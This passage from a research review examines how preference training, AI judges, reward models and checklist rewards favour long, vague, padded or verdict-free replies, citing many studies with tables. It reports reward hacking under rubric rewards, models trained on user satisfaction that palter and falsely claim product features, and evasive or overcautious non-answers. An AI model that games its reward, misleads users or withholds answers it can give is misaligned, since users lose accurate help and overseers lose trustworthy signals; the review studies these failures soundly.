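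In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this sum overstates the reward when the preferred reply is longer and understates it when the preferred reply is shorter. They conclude that long preferred replies contribute more to training. The DPO formula makes this conclusion less certain, because it also gives a pair less weight once the preferred reply's reward is well above the other's.

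Their experiment is more convincing than their argument. From one preference dataset, they took 27,000 pairs in which the preferred reply was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, on each set. The model averaged 51.0 across five benchmarks when the preferred replies were longer and 40.6 when they were shorter. Its score for following instructions fell from 37 to 6. The researchers then repeated the run with shorter preferred replies, but summed over an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each reply, and the average rose to 49.7. Both runs used the same pairs, so summing over unequal numbers of tokens must have caused most of the damage.

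When Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on the full dataset, ordinary DPO raised the model's average reply from 262 tokens to 372. A version of DPO with equal token counts still raised it to 339, so equalising the counts removed only about 30% of the growth.

Preferences in the data are the obvious candidate for explaining the rest. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO encourages verbosity if preferred replies are systematically longer than rejected ones. Training that makes a long reply more likely also makes the model more likely to continue at each point where it could have stopped.

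Replies don't always get longer, however. In the same study, the average reply from Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 420 tokens after DPO. Meta had already trained this model with RLHF and DPO, and the researchers think this made its reply length more stable.

Repeated rounds of training can strengthen a preference for length. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method that uses a model's own implicit reward to choose the preferred replies for the next round. Without a correction for length, the chosen replies were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The next round then trains on that gap, which is far larger than any in the human data above.

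Developers now correct for some of this. Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO objective. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that the model's developers average over tokens instead of summing, so that a difference in length isn't mistaken for a difference in quality.

### AI judges

An AI judge that replaces human raters has its own preferences about length. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare replies to three creative writing prompts, such as one for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer reply when the word counts differed enough.

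The longer posts may have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on a set of dialogues. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they chose the longer reply, but much less often when they chose the shorter one. On a measure of bias based on this gap, where 0 means no gap, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The human raters also tended to favour longer replies, so these scores measure bias in addition to the raters' own.

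Later judges differ much more from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them on 50 pairs, each made up of a reply and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expansion added elaboration but no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The score for each judge is

share of pairs where it preferred the longer reply − share where it preferred the shorter one

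A judge that always picks the longer reply scores +1, and one that always picks the shorter reply scores −1. A score of 0 can mean that the judge called every pair a tie or that its choices cancelled out.

| Judge | Score | Longer choices minus shorter choices, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
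| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

If Llama never called a tie, +0.44 would mean it chose the longer reply in 36 pairs and the shorter in 14. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs. Unless Claude called many ties, this could easily be chance, so the test is only weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter replies. The gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be easily explained by chance.

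Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which the shorter reply was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those with little or no preference for padding favoured the longer reply when the shorter one was missing content.

The test has some weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and its filler may differ from what other models or people write. Some readers might find elaboration helpful even if it adds no facts. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not apply to the models developers use as judges today.

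Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred replies with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale. Longer replies often have more formatting, so a policy trained on one of these judges could earn reward for both.

Length bias now varies in size and direction from one judge to another. The evidence for a reversal is firmer for reward models than for Claude. *One Bias After Another* found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity so heavily that they prefer some concise wrong answers to correct ones. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge or reward model they train against and keep checking the policy's replies during training. The same applies to checklist rewards, under which replies can also grow longer.

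## Do raters and reward models prefer answers that avoid a verdict?

Length bias favours reply D, which gives a verdict, as much as reply B, which doesn't. If training removes the verdict, judges must either like something else in B that D lacks or dislike D's verdict. A judge might like B's last line, "Ultimately, which source is safer depends on many factors", because it is vague, sounds cautious or takes no side. Reward models tend to favour vague replies, although people do not. Both people and reward models favour confident replies over hedged ones. On questions about values, people approve of a reply that takes no side almost as much as one that takes their side.

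### Vagueness

Vague replies in ordinary preference data usually differ from specific ones in other ways too. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore created pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

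For vagueness, the first rewrite had to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without giving enough detail about any. The second had to explain the aspect most relevant to the question in depth, at about the same length. Like B, the vague reply covers a lot in little detail. Matching the lengths largely rules out length as the reason for preferring the vague reply, but its wider coverage could still be the reason.

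Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Paid participants did this for four of the features. The vagueness questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. They knew the experiment's purpose, which may have made them harder on vague replies than other readers would be.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on the open Skywork dataset, and to three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward models scored the vague reply higher in about 61% of pairs. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half, so they predicted its choices no better than chance. The AI judges' choices also differed most from the human votes on vagueness and length.

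| Feature | Reward models chose the reply with more of it | Human majority chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Under 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% |

The length row helps explain why people pick longer replies, because GPT-4o was told to make these replies longer and change nothing else. People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, whereas longer replies won about 57% of votes in Chatbot Arena. This suggests that Arena visitors were mostly rewarding what the extra words contained. But the human votes on the length pairs were noisy. The agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs with a clear majority. A tie also counted against the longer reply.

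Averaged across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. These averages show that reward models and people can have opposite preferences on the same pairs, though they don't measure vagueness by itself.

The vagueness result has two limits as evidence about padded non-answers. First, all the questions were scientific, and none were political. A typical one was "How has clarification question generation been studied in the NLP [natural language processing] community?" Such a question asks for a description, so a reply can be vague without leaving out a verdict. Second, formatting may have affected the result, because these reward models strongly prefer lists. In the paper's printed example, the vague reply is a list of labelled topics and the specific one is prose.

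It isn't clear why the reward models favour vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one reply was structured, the human label favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4%. For vagueness, the correlation with human labels was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the specific reply, so the models don't seem to have learned the preference directly from the labels. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong and so are penalised less often. Another possibility is that the reward models learned to score lists and coverage highly, and vague overviews have plenty of both.

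### Retraining the reward models

To reduce the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither reply was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected reply vague. They then trained the reward models further to score the chosen reply above the vague one. Training on about 1,000 such pairs lowered the rate at which the models chose vague replies by 30 percentage points and their disagreement with people by 23 points.

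For the other features, disagreement fell by 17 points for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by 5 for structure and 4 for sycophancy. With only 100 test pairs per feature, the changes for length, structure and sycophancy could easily be due to chance. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

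The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together. This lowered the rate for vague replies from 61% to 38.5%, which they describe as much closer to the human rate, and the rate for longer replies from 60.1% to 45.2%. So a modest amount of data can correct much of a reward model's bias towards vagueness without an obvious loss elsewhere.

The test may overstate how well the method works, though. GPT-4o wrote the vague replies for both training and testing from the same kind of instruction, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vagueness. In the new pairs, the vague reply is always the rejected one, so the reward models get no example of a question for which a broad overview is best. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models, so they couldn't see whether its replies became more specific.

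### Hedging

Reward models tend to penalise expressions of doubt, even though a judge that likes vagueness might be expected to like them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line to the end of replies from RewardBench, stating a confidence from 0 to 10. They drew high confidence values at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. When two copies of a reply differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even for replies that RewardBench lists as the worse of a pair, where low confidence would often be more honest.

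In another version, the worse reply had the high confidence score and the better reply had the low one. The reward models then chose the worse reply far more often than they did without the added lines, so a confidence score at the end of a reply could outweigh differences between the replies themselves.

This preference can affect a policy trained against the reward model. Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, without written reasoning, the gap was 46 percentage points before preference training and 55 points after training against an ordinary reward model on prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence score. The gap was 40 points when they used a reward model retrained to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence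 on bad ones.

Preference training does not always widen this gap. When none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, the gap narrowed slightly, to 43 points. The experiment is also weak evidence of how judges react to phrases such as "I am not sure, but", because people rarely hedge by writing "Confidence: 2".

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested tone instead. The researchers told five models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Annotators who could not see these instructions gave the cautious replies the lowest ratings. Across all the replies, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

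Mistakes were also harder to spot in assertive replies. One group of annotators marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the replies more carefully. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Replies in which annotators marked a factual error | Replies in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
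| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators flagged errors in assertive replies at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate, but in cautious replies at more than half the researchers' rate. A confident verdict may therefore lose little reward even when it is wrong, at least if the rater has no prior opinion on the matter.

However, the cautious instruction also changed the content of the replies. When one model was told to answer cautiously and asked for a sloe gin recipe, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark that reply down for the missing recipe rather than the hedge. Cautious replies also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The low ratings are therefore weaker evidence of a penalty for hedging than the reward model experiment, in which the two replies were otherwise identical.

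Together, these results count against the simple claim that preference training rewards caution. Lamparth and colleagues even found that a policy became overconfident when they penalised length. InstructGPT's pumpkin reply may be an exception, because OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility. A penalty on hedging wouldn't hurt B's score, because B contains hardly any hedging.

### Evasive wording after training

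Preference training can reduce honest hedges while increasing evasive wording. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. In one set of tests, the model advised a shopper who asked about a product feature listed in a table that only the model could see.

When the table didn't specify the feature, Llama 3 8B acknowledged that it was unknown in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% after. It claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the share of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training taught the model to give the verdict that shoppers wanted to hear rather than to withhold one.

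Yet many of these claims were evasive. In one example, a shopper needed a television with an OLED screen. Before training, Llama 2 7B replied that two of the three televisions had no panel type listed and the third was not OLED. After training, it wrote that the first two "could potentially deliver" a better picture with deeper blacks. The shopper would probably infer that they were OLED, though the reply never states this.

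Liang and colleagues had an AI judge, o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading language. *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "it could be argued". *Empty rhetoric* is fluent text with no substance. *Paltering* is using selective truths to mislead, and *unverified claims* are assertions without evidence. Besides the shopping tests, they used a set of political prompts and 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of AI adviser. The table shows how much the share of replies with each kind of language rose after training, apparently in percentage points.

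| | Shopping | AI advisers | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Weasel words and empty rhetoric are the two kinds most like B. On the political prompts, they rose more than the other kinds did, though by less than in the shopping tests. Users in the shopping tests also became much happier with the replies, and more than 80% of replies received the top rating after training.

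Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of the four kinds of language hurt the shoppers' decisions. After training, weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant effect. The harm associated with paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, nearly doubled, making it the most damaging of the four in this setting.

The researchers also tested five larger models on the political prompts. When asked for political opinions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used weasel words in 36% of replies and GPT-4o-mini in 83%. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 91% on conspiracy theories that the user raised in bad faith. Many conspiracy theories have a factual answer, so weasel words are harder to defend there than on political opinions. But we can't tell from these figures whether preference training was the cause, because the researchers didn't compare these models with versions from before that training.

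The labels are uncertain. People who judged the same replies agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, with a coefficient between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. The term "weasel words" also covers both vagueness and hedging. A reply that a drug "may help some patients" could be evasive or accurate, depending on the evidence.

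### Replies that take no side

Raters might also avoid verdicts they disagree with. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, using 20 US disputes over values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit and collected eight replies to each, five of which were ordinary replies from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced reply gave both sides equal space and summed up the trade-offs, and GPT-5.4 was told not to take a side in it. All the replies had a target or limit of 150 words.

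The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one reply about each. They didn't know which model had written a reply or what instructions the model had been given. The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. Approval ratings run from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

| Reply | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
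|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People preferred replies that took their side, but on average their approval was less than 10% lower when the reply was balanced. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2%. The drop in approval was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all.

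For a reward model trained on ratings from both sides, the more important comparison is the average across all raters. If the raters are evenly split, a reply that takes a side averages about 0.61 and the balanced reply about 0.69. More generally, suppose that a share p of raters agrees with the side a reply takes. The one-sided reply has the higher average only if

0.745p + 0.475(1 − p) > 0.685

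which means that p must be above about 78%. (The formula uses the average of the two sides' figures.) Taking a side therefore costs approval unless nearly four in five raters already agree with it. This is how a verdict could lose reward even though most people like verdicts they share.

The comments suggest that, as in *PRISM-X*, the lack of a verdict rarely counted against a reply. Participants explained what they liked or disliked, and an AI model sorted the comments that accompanied very high or very low ratings. Only 4% of balanced replies received a very low rating, against 14% of one-sided replies. Of the comments on these low-rated balanced replies, 18% complained that the reply didn't answer the question or misread it, which amounts to less than 1% of all balanced replies. Some people did value a verdict. One participant praised an ordinary reply on gun control because it gave its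 answer immediately, and 20% of the comments on well-liked ordinary replies praised a reasoned stance.

These results don't show that the raters were biased. The questions were about values and had no factual answer, so a balanced reply was often a good one. For the nuclear question, the result would depend on how many raters believed the correct verdict and how harshly the others marked it down.

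The study also lacks an equivalent of D. Only the balanced replies included both sides' arguments, so people who liked them may have been rewarding the extra coverage rather than the missing verdict. A reply that set out both sides fairly and then chose one might have scored higher than either kind. Because all the replies were short, the study also doesn't test whether people tolerate padding.

### Padded replies and open refusals

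If raters dislike open refusals more than missing verdicts, a model that will not commit to an answer gets a higher reward for a response without a verdict than for an open refusal. The best evidence on refusals comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. In its first experiment, annotators checked 900 outputs, most of them written by models, for ten types of error. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the predicted quality rating more than any other error. Factual errors had a much smaller effect.

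Padded non-answers didn't have their own category. The instructions explicitly allowed a poor attempt at answering, so B would not have counted as a refusal. B also isn't harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive or off topic, so an annotator might find nothing wrong with it except the claim in its last line.

Some real replies neither answer the question nor openly refuse. For example, when asked for the sloe gin recipe with no instruction on tone, Llama 2 13B greeted the user, warned that making it might be illegal or dangerous, and mentioned alternatives without naming any.

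None of these studies directly compares refusals with balanced replies that give no verdict. Stray and colleagues remark that a refusal could be free of political slant and still fail to win approval, but they didn't test refusals. The evidence only suggests that raters would prefer the balanced replies, because they penalised refusals heavily in one study and balanced replies without a verdict only slightly in another. The two studies used different tasks, raters and scales.

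### The equal-length test

The decisive experiment would compare B with D, which would differ only in whether they give a verdict. Researchers would start with questions that the evidence settles and write a full reply to each, with the verdict in the first and last sentences (D). They would then replace only those two sentences with noncommittal ones of the same length (B). Having people, reward models and AI judges all compare the same pairs would also show where any preference for B first appears.

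None of the studies above ran this test. PARETO comes closest, but its one-sided and balanced replies differ in coverage, and its questions have no settled answer. The vagueness pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are matched for length but differ in detail and coverage, and their questions don't ask for a verdict.

If D scored clearly higher than B, that would mean that biases towards length and coverage lead to long answers, and that B must have another cause. If the two scored about the same, the verdict would not add to the reward, and training would not favour keeping it. If B scored higher, training would directly favour removing the verdict.

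Training amplifies small leads, so even a very small preference for B would matter. If a reward model scored B only 0.1 higher than D, B would win 52.5% of comparisons, but training with β at 0.1 would multiply its odds against D by about 2.7. Researchers would need about 3,100 human votes to have an 80% chance of detecting such a preference at the usual 5% significance level. Reward models are easier to test because they score each reply, which reveals differences too small to show up in a few hundred votes.

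The experiment should also include replies with the wrong verdict, because a policy can't always determine whether its verdict is right. Suppose, using invented scores, that a correct verdict gets 2.0, no verdict gets 1.8 and a wrong verdict gets 0. A policy that is right with probability q then averages 2q when it gives a verdict, which exceeds 1.8 only if q is above 90%. A policy that is right 85% of the time would score higher by writing B. Training could therefore teach the model to avoid verdicts on difficult questions even if D beat B in every direct comparison. If raters rarely notice errors in assertive replies, however, wrong verdicts are penalised less, and giving a verdict becomes worthwhile at a lower q.

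Showing raters the replies separately or side by side could also change the result. In PARETO, participants saw each reply by itself, so they had no version with a verdict to compare it with. B's omission would be much easier to notice in a side-by-side comparison. A thorough test would use both methods and add a hedged verdict and an open refusal, to measure separately how much raters penalise expressing doubt, leaving out the answer and declining to help. Researchers have tried something similar with checklist rewards, deleting the key advice from a reply to see whether its score falls.

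## Do checklist rewards favour coverage over a decision?

A checklist reward looks like a good safeguard against padded non-answers, because developers can simply put the verdict on the list. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, give the usual formula for turning the AI judge's marks into a score, a weighted average:

score = weight of the criteria met / weight of all the criteria

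Some checklists also contain faults to avoid, and a reply that commits one scores lower.

In information retrieval, *recall* is the share of the wanted items that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of the found items that were wanted. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eat Your Precision* that checklist rewards measure recall but not precision. A reply earns credit for each wanted point it contains, but another 500 words of repetition don't lower its score unless a criterion forbids them.

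### Seven criteria for the nuclear question

Suppose a checklist for the nuclear question has seven equally weighted criteria. A reply meets one by saying that nuclear power is safer than coal per unit of electricity. It meets the other six by discussing accidents, air pollution, mining, radioactive waste, regulation and climate change.

| Reply | Gives the verdict | Other criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
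| A (short answer) | Yes | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| B (padded non-answer) | No | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| C (open refusal) | No | 0 | 0 |
| D (B with A's verdict) | Yes | 6 | 7/7 = 1.00 |

B scores twice as high as A without answering the question. If β is 0.1, its lead of 0.43 multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 73. Tripling the weight of the verdict would still leave B ahead, with 6/9 to A's 5/9. A would score higher only if the verdict weighed more than four times as much as each of the other criteria.

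However, D beats them both, so this checklist favours long replies but not non-answers. It even encourages guessing. A version of D with the wrong verdict still meets six criteria and ties with B, so a policy loses no reward by giving a verdict.

A policy could still end up writing B. If the developers left the verdict off the list, B and D would tie. If the verdict is on the list, it may be the hardest criterion to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about medical advice. Deciding correctly how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't always manage, while its earlier training means it needs almost no further training to add a reminder to drink water. If both earn the same reward, the policy has no incentive to learn the harder one first.

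### Most criteria ask for more content

Real checklists are much longer than this one, and most of their criteria reward the presence of something. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria from RubricHub, a large collection of prompts with AI-written checklists. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easy to list the facts a reply should contain, but very hard to list every way it could be bloated, misleading or off the point.

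A verdict also counts as something present in a reply, so these percentages don't measure how much weight verdicts receive. But the changes during training are informative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO, which has the model write several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the share of each kind of criterion that the medical replies met before and after training.

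| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

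Criteria that required a specific assertion, such as "nuclear power is safer than coal", carried about half the weight. But the replies improved much more on criteria that required disclaimers or mentions of topics, which take less knowledge to satisfy.

The average reply grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three frontier models then compared the trained and untrained models' replies. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall.

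The judges' instructions may explain part of the reversal. When they worked without the checklist, they had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate reply. None of their scales measured whether the reply reached a conclusion. The experiment is therefore good evidence of padding but weak evidence about whether replies reach a conclusion.

The study also can't prove that the imbalance in the criteria caused the padding. Among replies to the same prompt from different stages of training, longer ones met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), while length made no difference to the other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation only, and they trained each configuration once. On HealthBench's prompts, the same model's replies grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24.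 The researchers consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But the model was trained on RubricHub's checklists, so HealthBench's criteria can't have shaped its replies.

Errors by the judge add another problem. When GPT-4o-mini marked the criteria during medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which was the judge used when the reversal described above happened, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the errors came from accepting one part of a criterion that had several, and a fifth from accepting anything on the right topic. A judge that accepts anything on the right topic might credit B's last line, "which source is safer depends on many factors", as a statement of which source is safer. B would then score 7/7, and D would gain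 no advantage from giving a verdict.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to measuring decisions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* was its score on the checklist written for each question. *Appropriateness* was its score on separate criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. One criterion is whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

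Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Replies became almost four times as long, averaging 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. Another reply didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters. That reply resembles D with its verdict moved to the middle, and in an emergency it may be little better than B.

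Scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the AI judge used for these replies, agreed with physicians' marks almost as closely as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Appropriateness also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4, when a second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the replies. With a third judge, from the same family as the one used in training, it fell by only 8.2 points. Because it fell with all three judges, the drop itself is more certain than its size.

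To find out what raised the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | +1.1 |

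Deleting the key advice changed the score no more than a paraphrase did. The medical checklists had about 30 criteria, so each was worth roughly three points, and a loss of 0.9 points means the deletion rarely changed the result on even one criterion. Some answers may have repeated the advice elsewhere, and others may never have met the criterion. In either case, training on this reward would do almost nothing to make a policy keep the most important sentence.

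The second row shows that this checklist reward gave no credit for naming a broad topic, whereas ordinary reward models tend to favour vague replies. B's general remarks might therefore score less than 0.86 on a real checklist, and a model trained on such a checklist would be more likely to list specific pollutants and accidents than to say that coal "affects air quality".

The results differed by subject. To compare across four of the subjects, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness: a reply should deal with the main request first, suit the user's circumstances, avoid repetition and unhelpful material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. Two AI judges also compared the trained and untrained models' replies without seeing any checklist.

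| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The percentages leave out ties and pairs in which the judge changed its mind when the order of the replies changed.

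In science, the share of replies that avoided repetition and unhelpful material fell by about 35 points, but the share that dealt with the main request first rose by one point. Most of the fall in dialogue also came from repetition and unhelpful material. So in science, at least, training produced padded answers like D, not padded non-answers like B. The two judges apparently disagreed about whether the more complete replies were worth the extra length. The researchers could not explain why writing improved, though they suggest that those policies may have integrated the extra material instead of tacking it on.

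### Why shorter replies were no better

Verbosity is an obvious possible explanation, and some evaluations on HealthBench now penalise longer replies. In a test of this explanation, halving the maximum reply length during medical training made replies 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1.

A shorter limit doesn't change what each criterion is worth. If B had to fit into half the space, it could cover each topic in one sentence instead of two or three and still meet the same six criteria. Replacing one of those sentences with the verdict would leave its score unchanged, so the limit gives the policy no reason to do this.

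However, the test doesn't show what would happen if replies returned to their original length, because the shortened replies still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. Only a larger penalty for moving away from the untrained model brought replies close to that length. They then averaged 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4. The policy had hardly learned anything, so this result can't separate the effect of length from the effect of learning so little.

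There is better evidence that the training data wasn't at fault. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example replies, instead of rewarding it for each criterion, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3.

### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' remedy, *ProRubric*, changes how the marks add up. Before training, an AI model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the reply contains.

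For the nuclear question, one group could contain the verdict, accidents and air pollution, and the other could contain mining, waste, regulation and climate change. A completes the first group and scores 3/7. B gets no credit for the first group because it gives no verdict, but it completes the second and scores 4/7. With grouping, B still leads, but by 1/7 instead of 3/7.

If the second group has the failure clause "the discussion of these topics leaves the reader without an answer", B loses its remaining group and scores 0, while A keeps its 3/7. D still scores 7/7, so training will favour D over A if the policy can write D.

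Putting all seven criteria in a single group would also stop B from scoring, but A would get 0 as well. GRPO learns from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, so it would learn nothing from comparing A and B. When the researchers tried a single group, about two thirds of the sets of replies received identical rewards.

The table shows how the medical model did under different rewards.

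| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary checklist | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary, with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Ordinary, plus "answer what was asked" | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
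| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus "answer what was asked" | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary checklist training had lost, with slightly higher coverage. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8 under ProRubric and 29.5 under the ordinary reward. But the elaborate grouping may not be necessary in medicine, where an AI judge that read the same checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did just as well. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns a fixed reward by itself. In science, though, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler versions recovered no more than 3.2.

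Its main weakness is that it still adds up the scores from separate groups, so a reply can make up for failing one group by completing others. Replies were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and still less appropriate. In the editing test, recommending a needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2. The failure clause in the nuclear example works because it explicitly names the missing answer, but ProRubric's actual clauses only slightly increased the penalty for leaving out the key advice.

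The added criterion in the table required each reply to answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The AI judge used it mainly to penalise extra material. The untrained model's answers failed it 54.0% of the time. The failure rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added checklist terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. So even a criterion about answering the question may not detect a missing answer unless it specifies what the answer is.

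### Charging for unnecessary sentences

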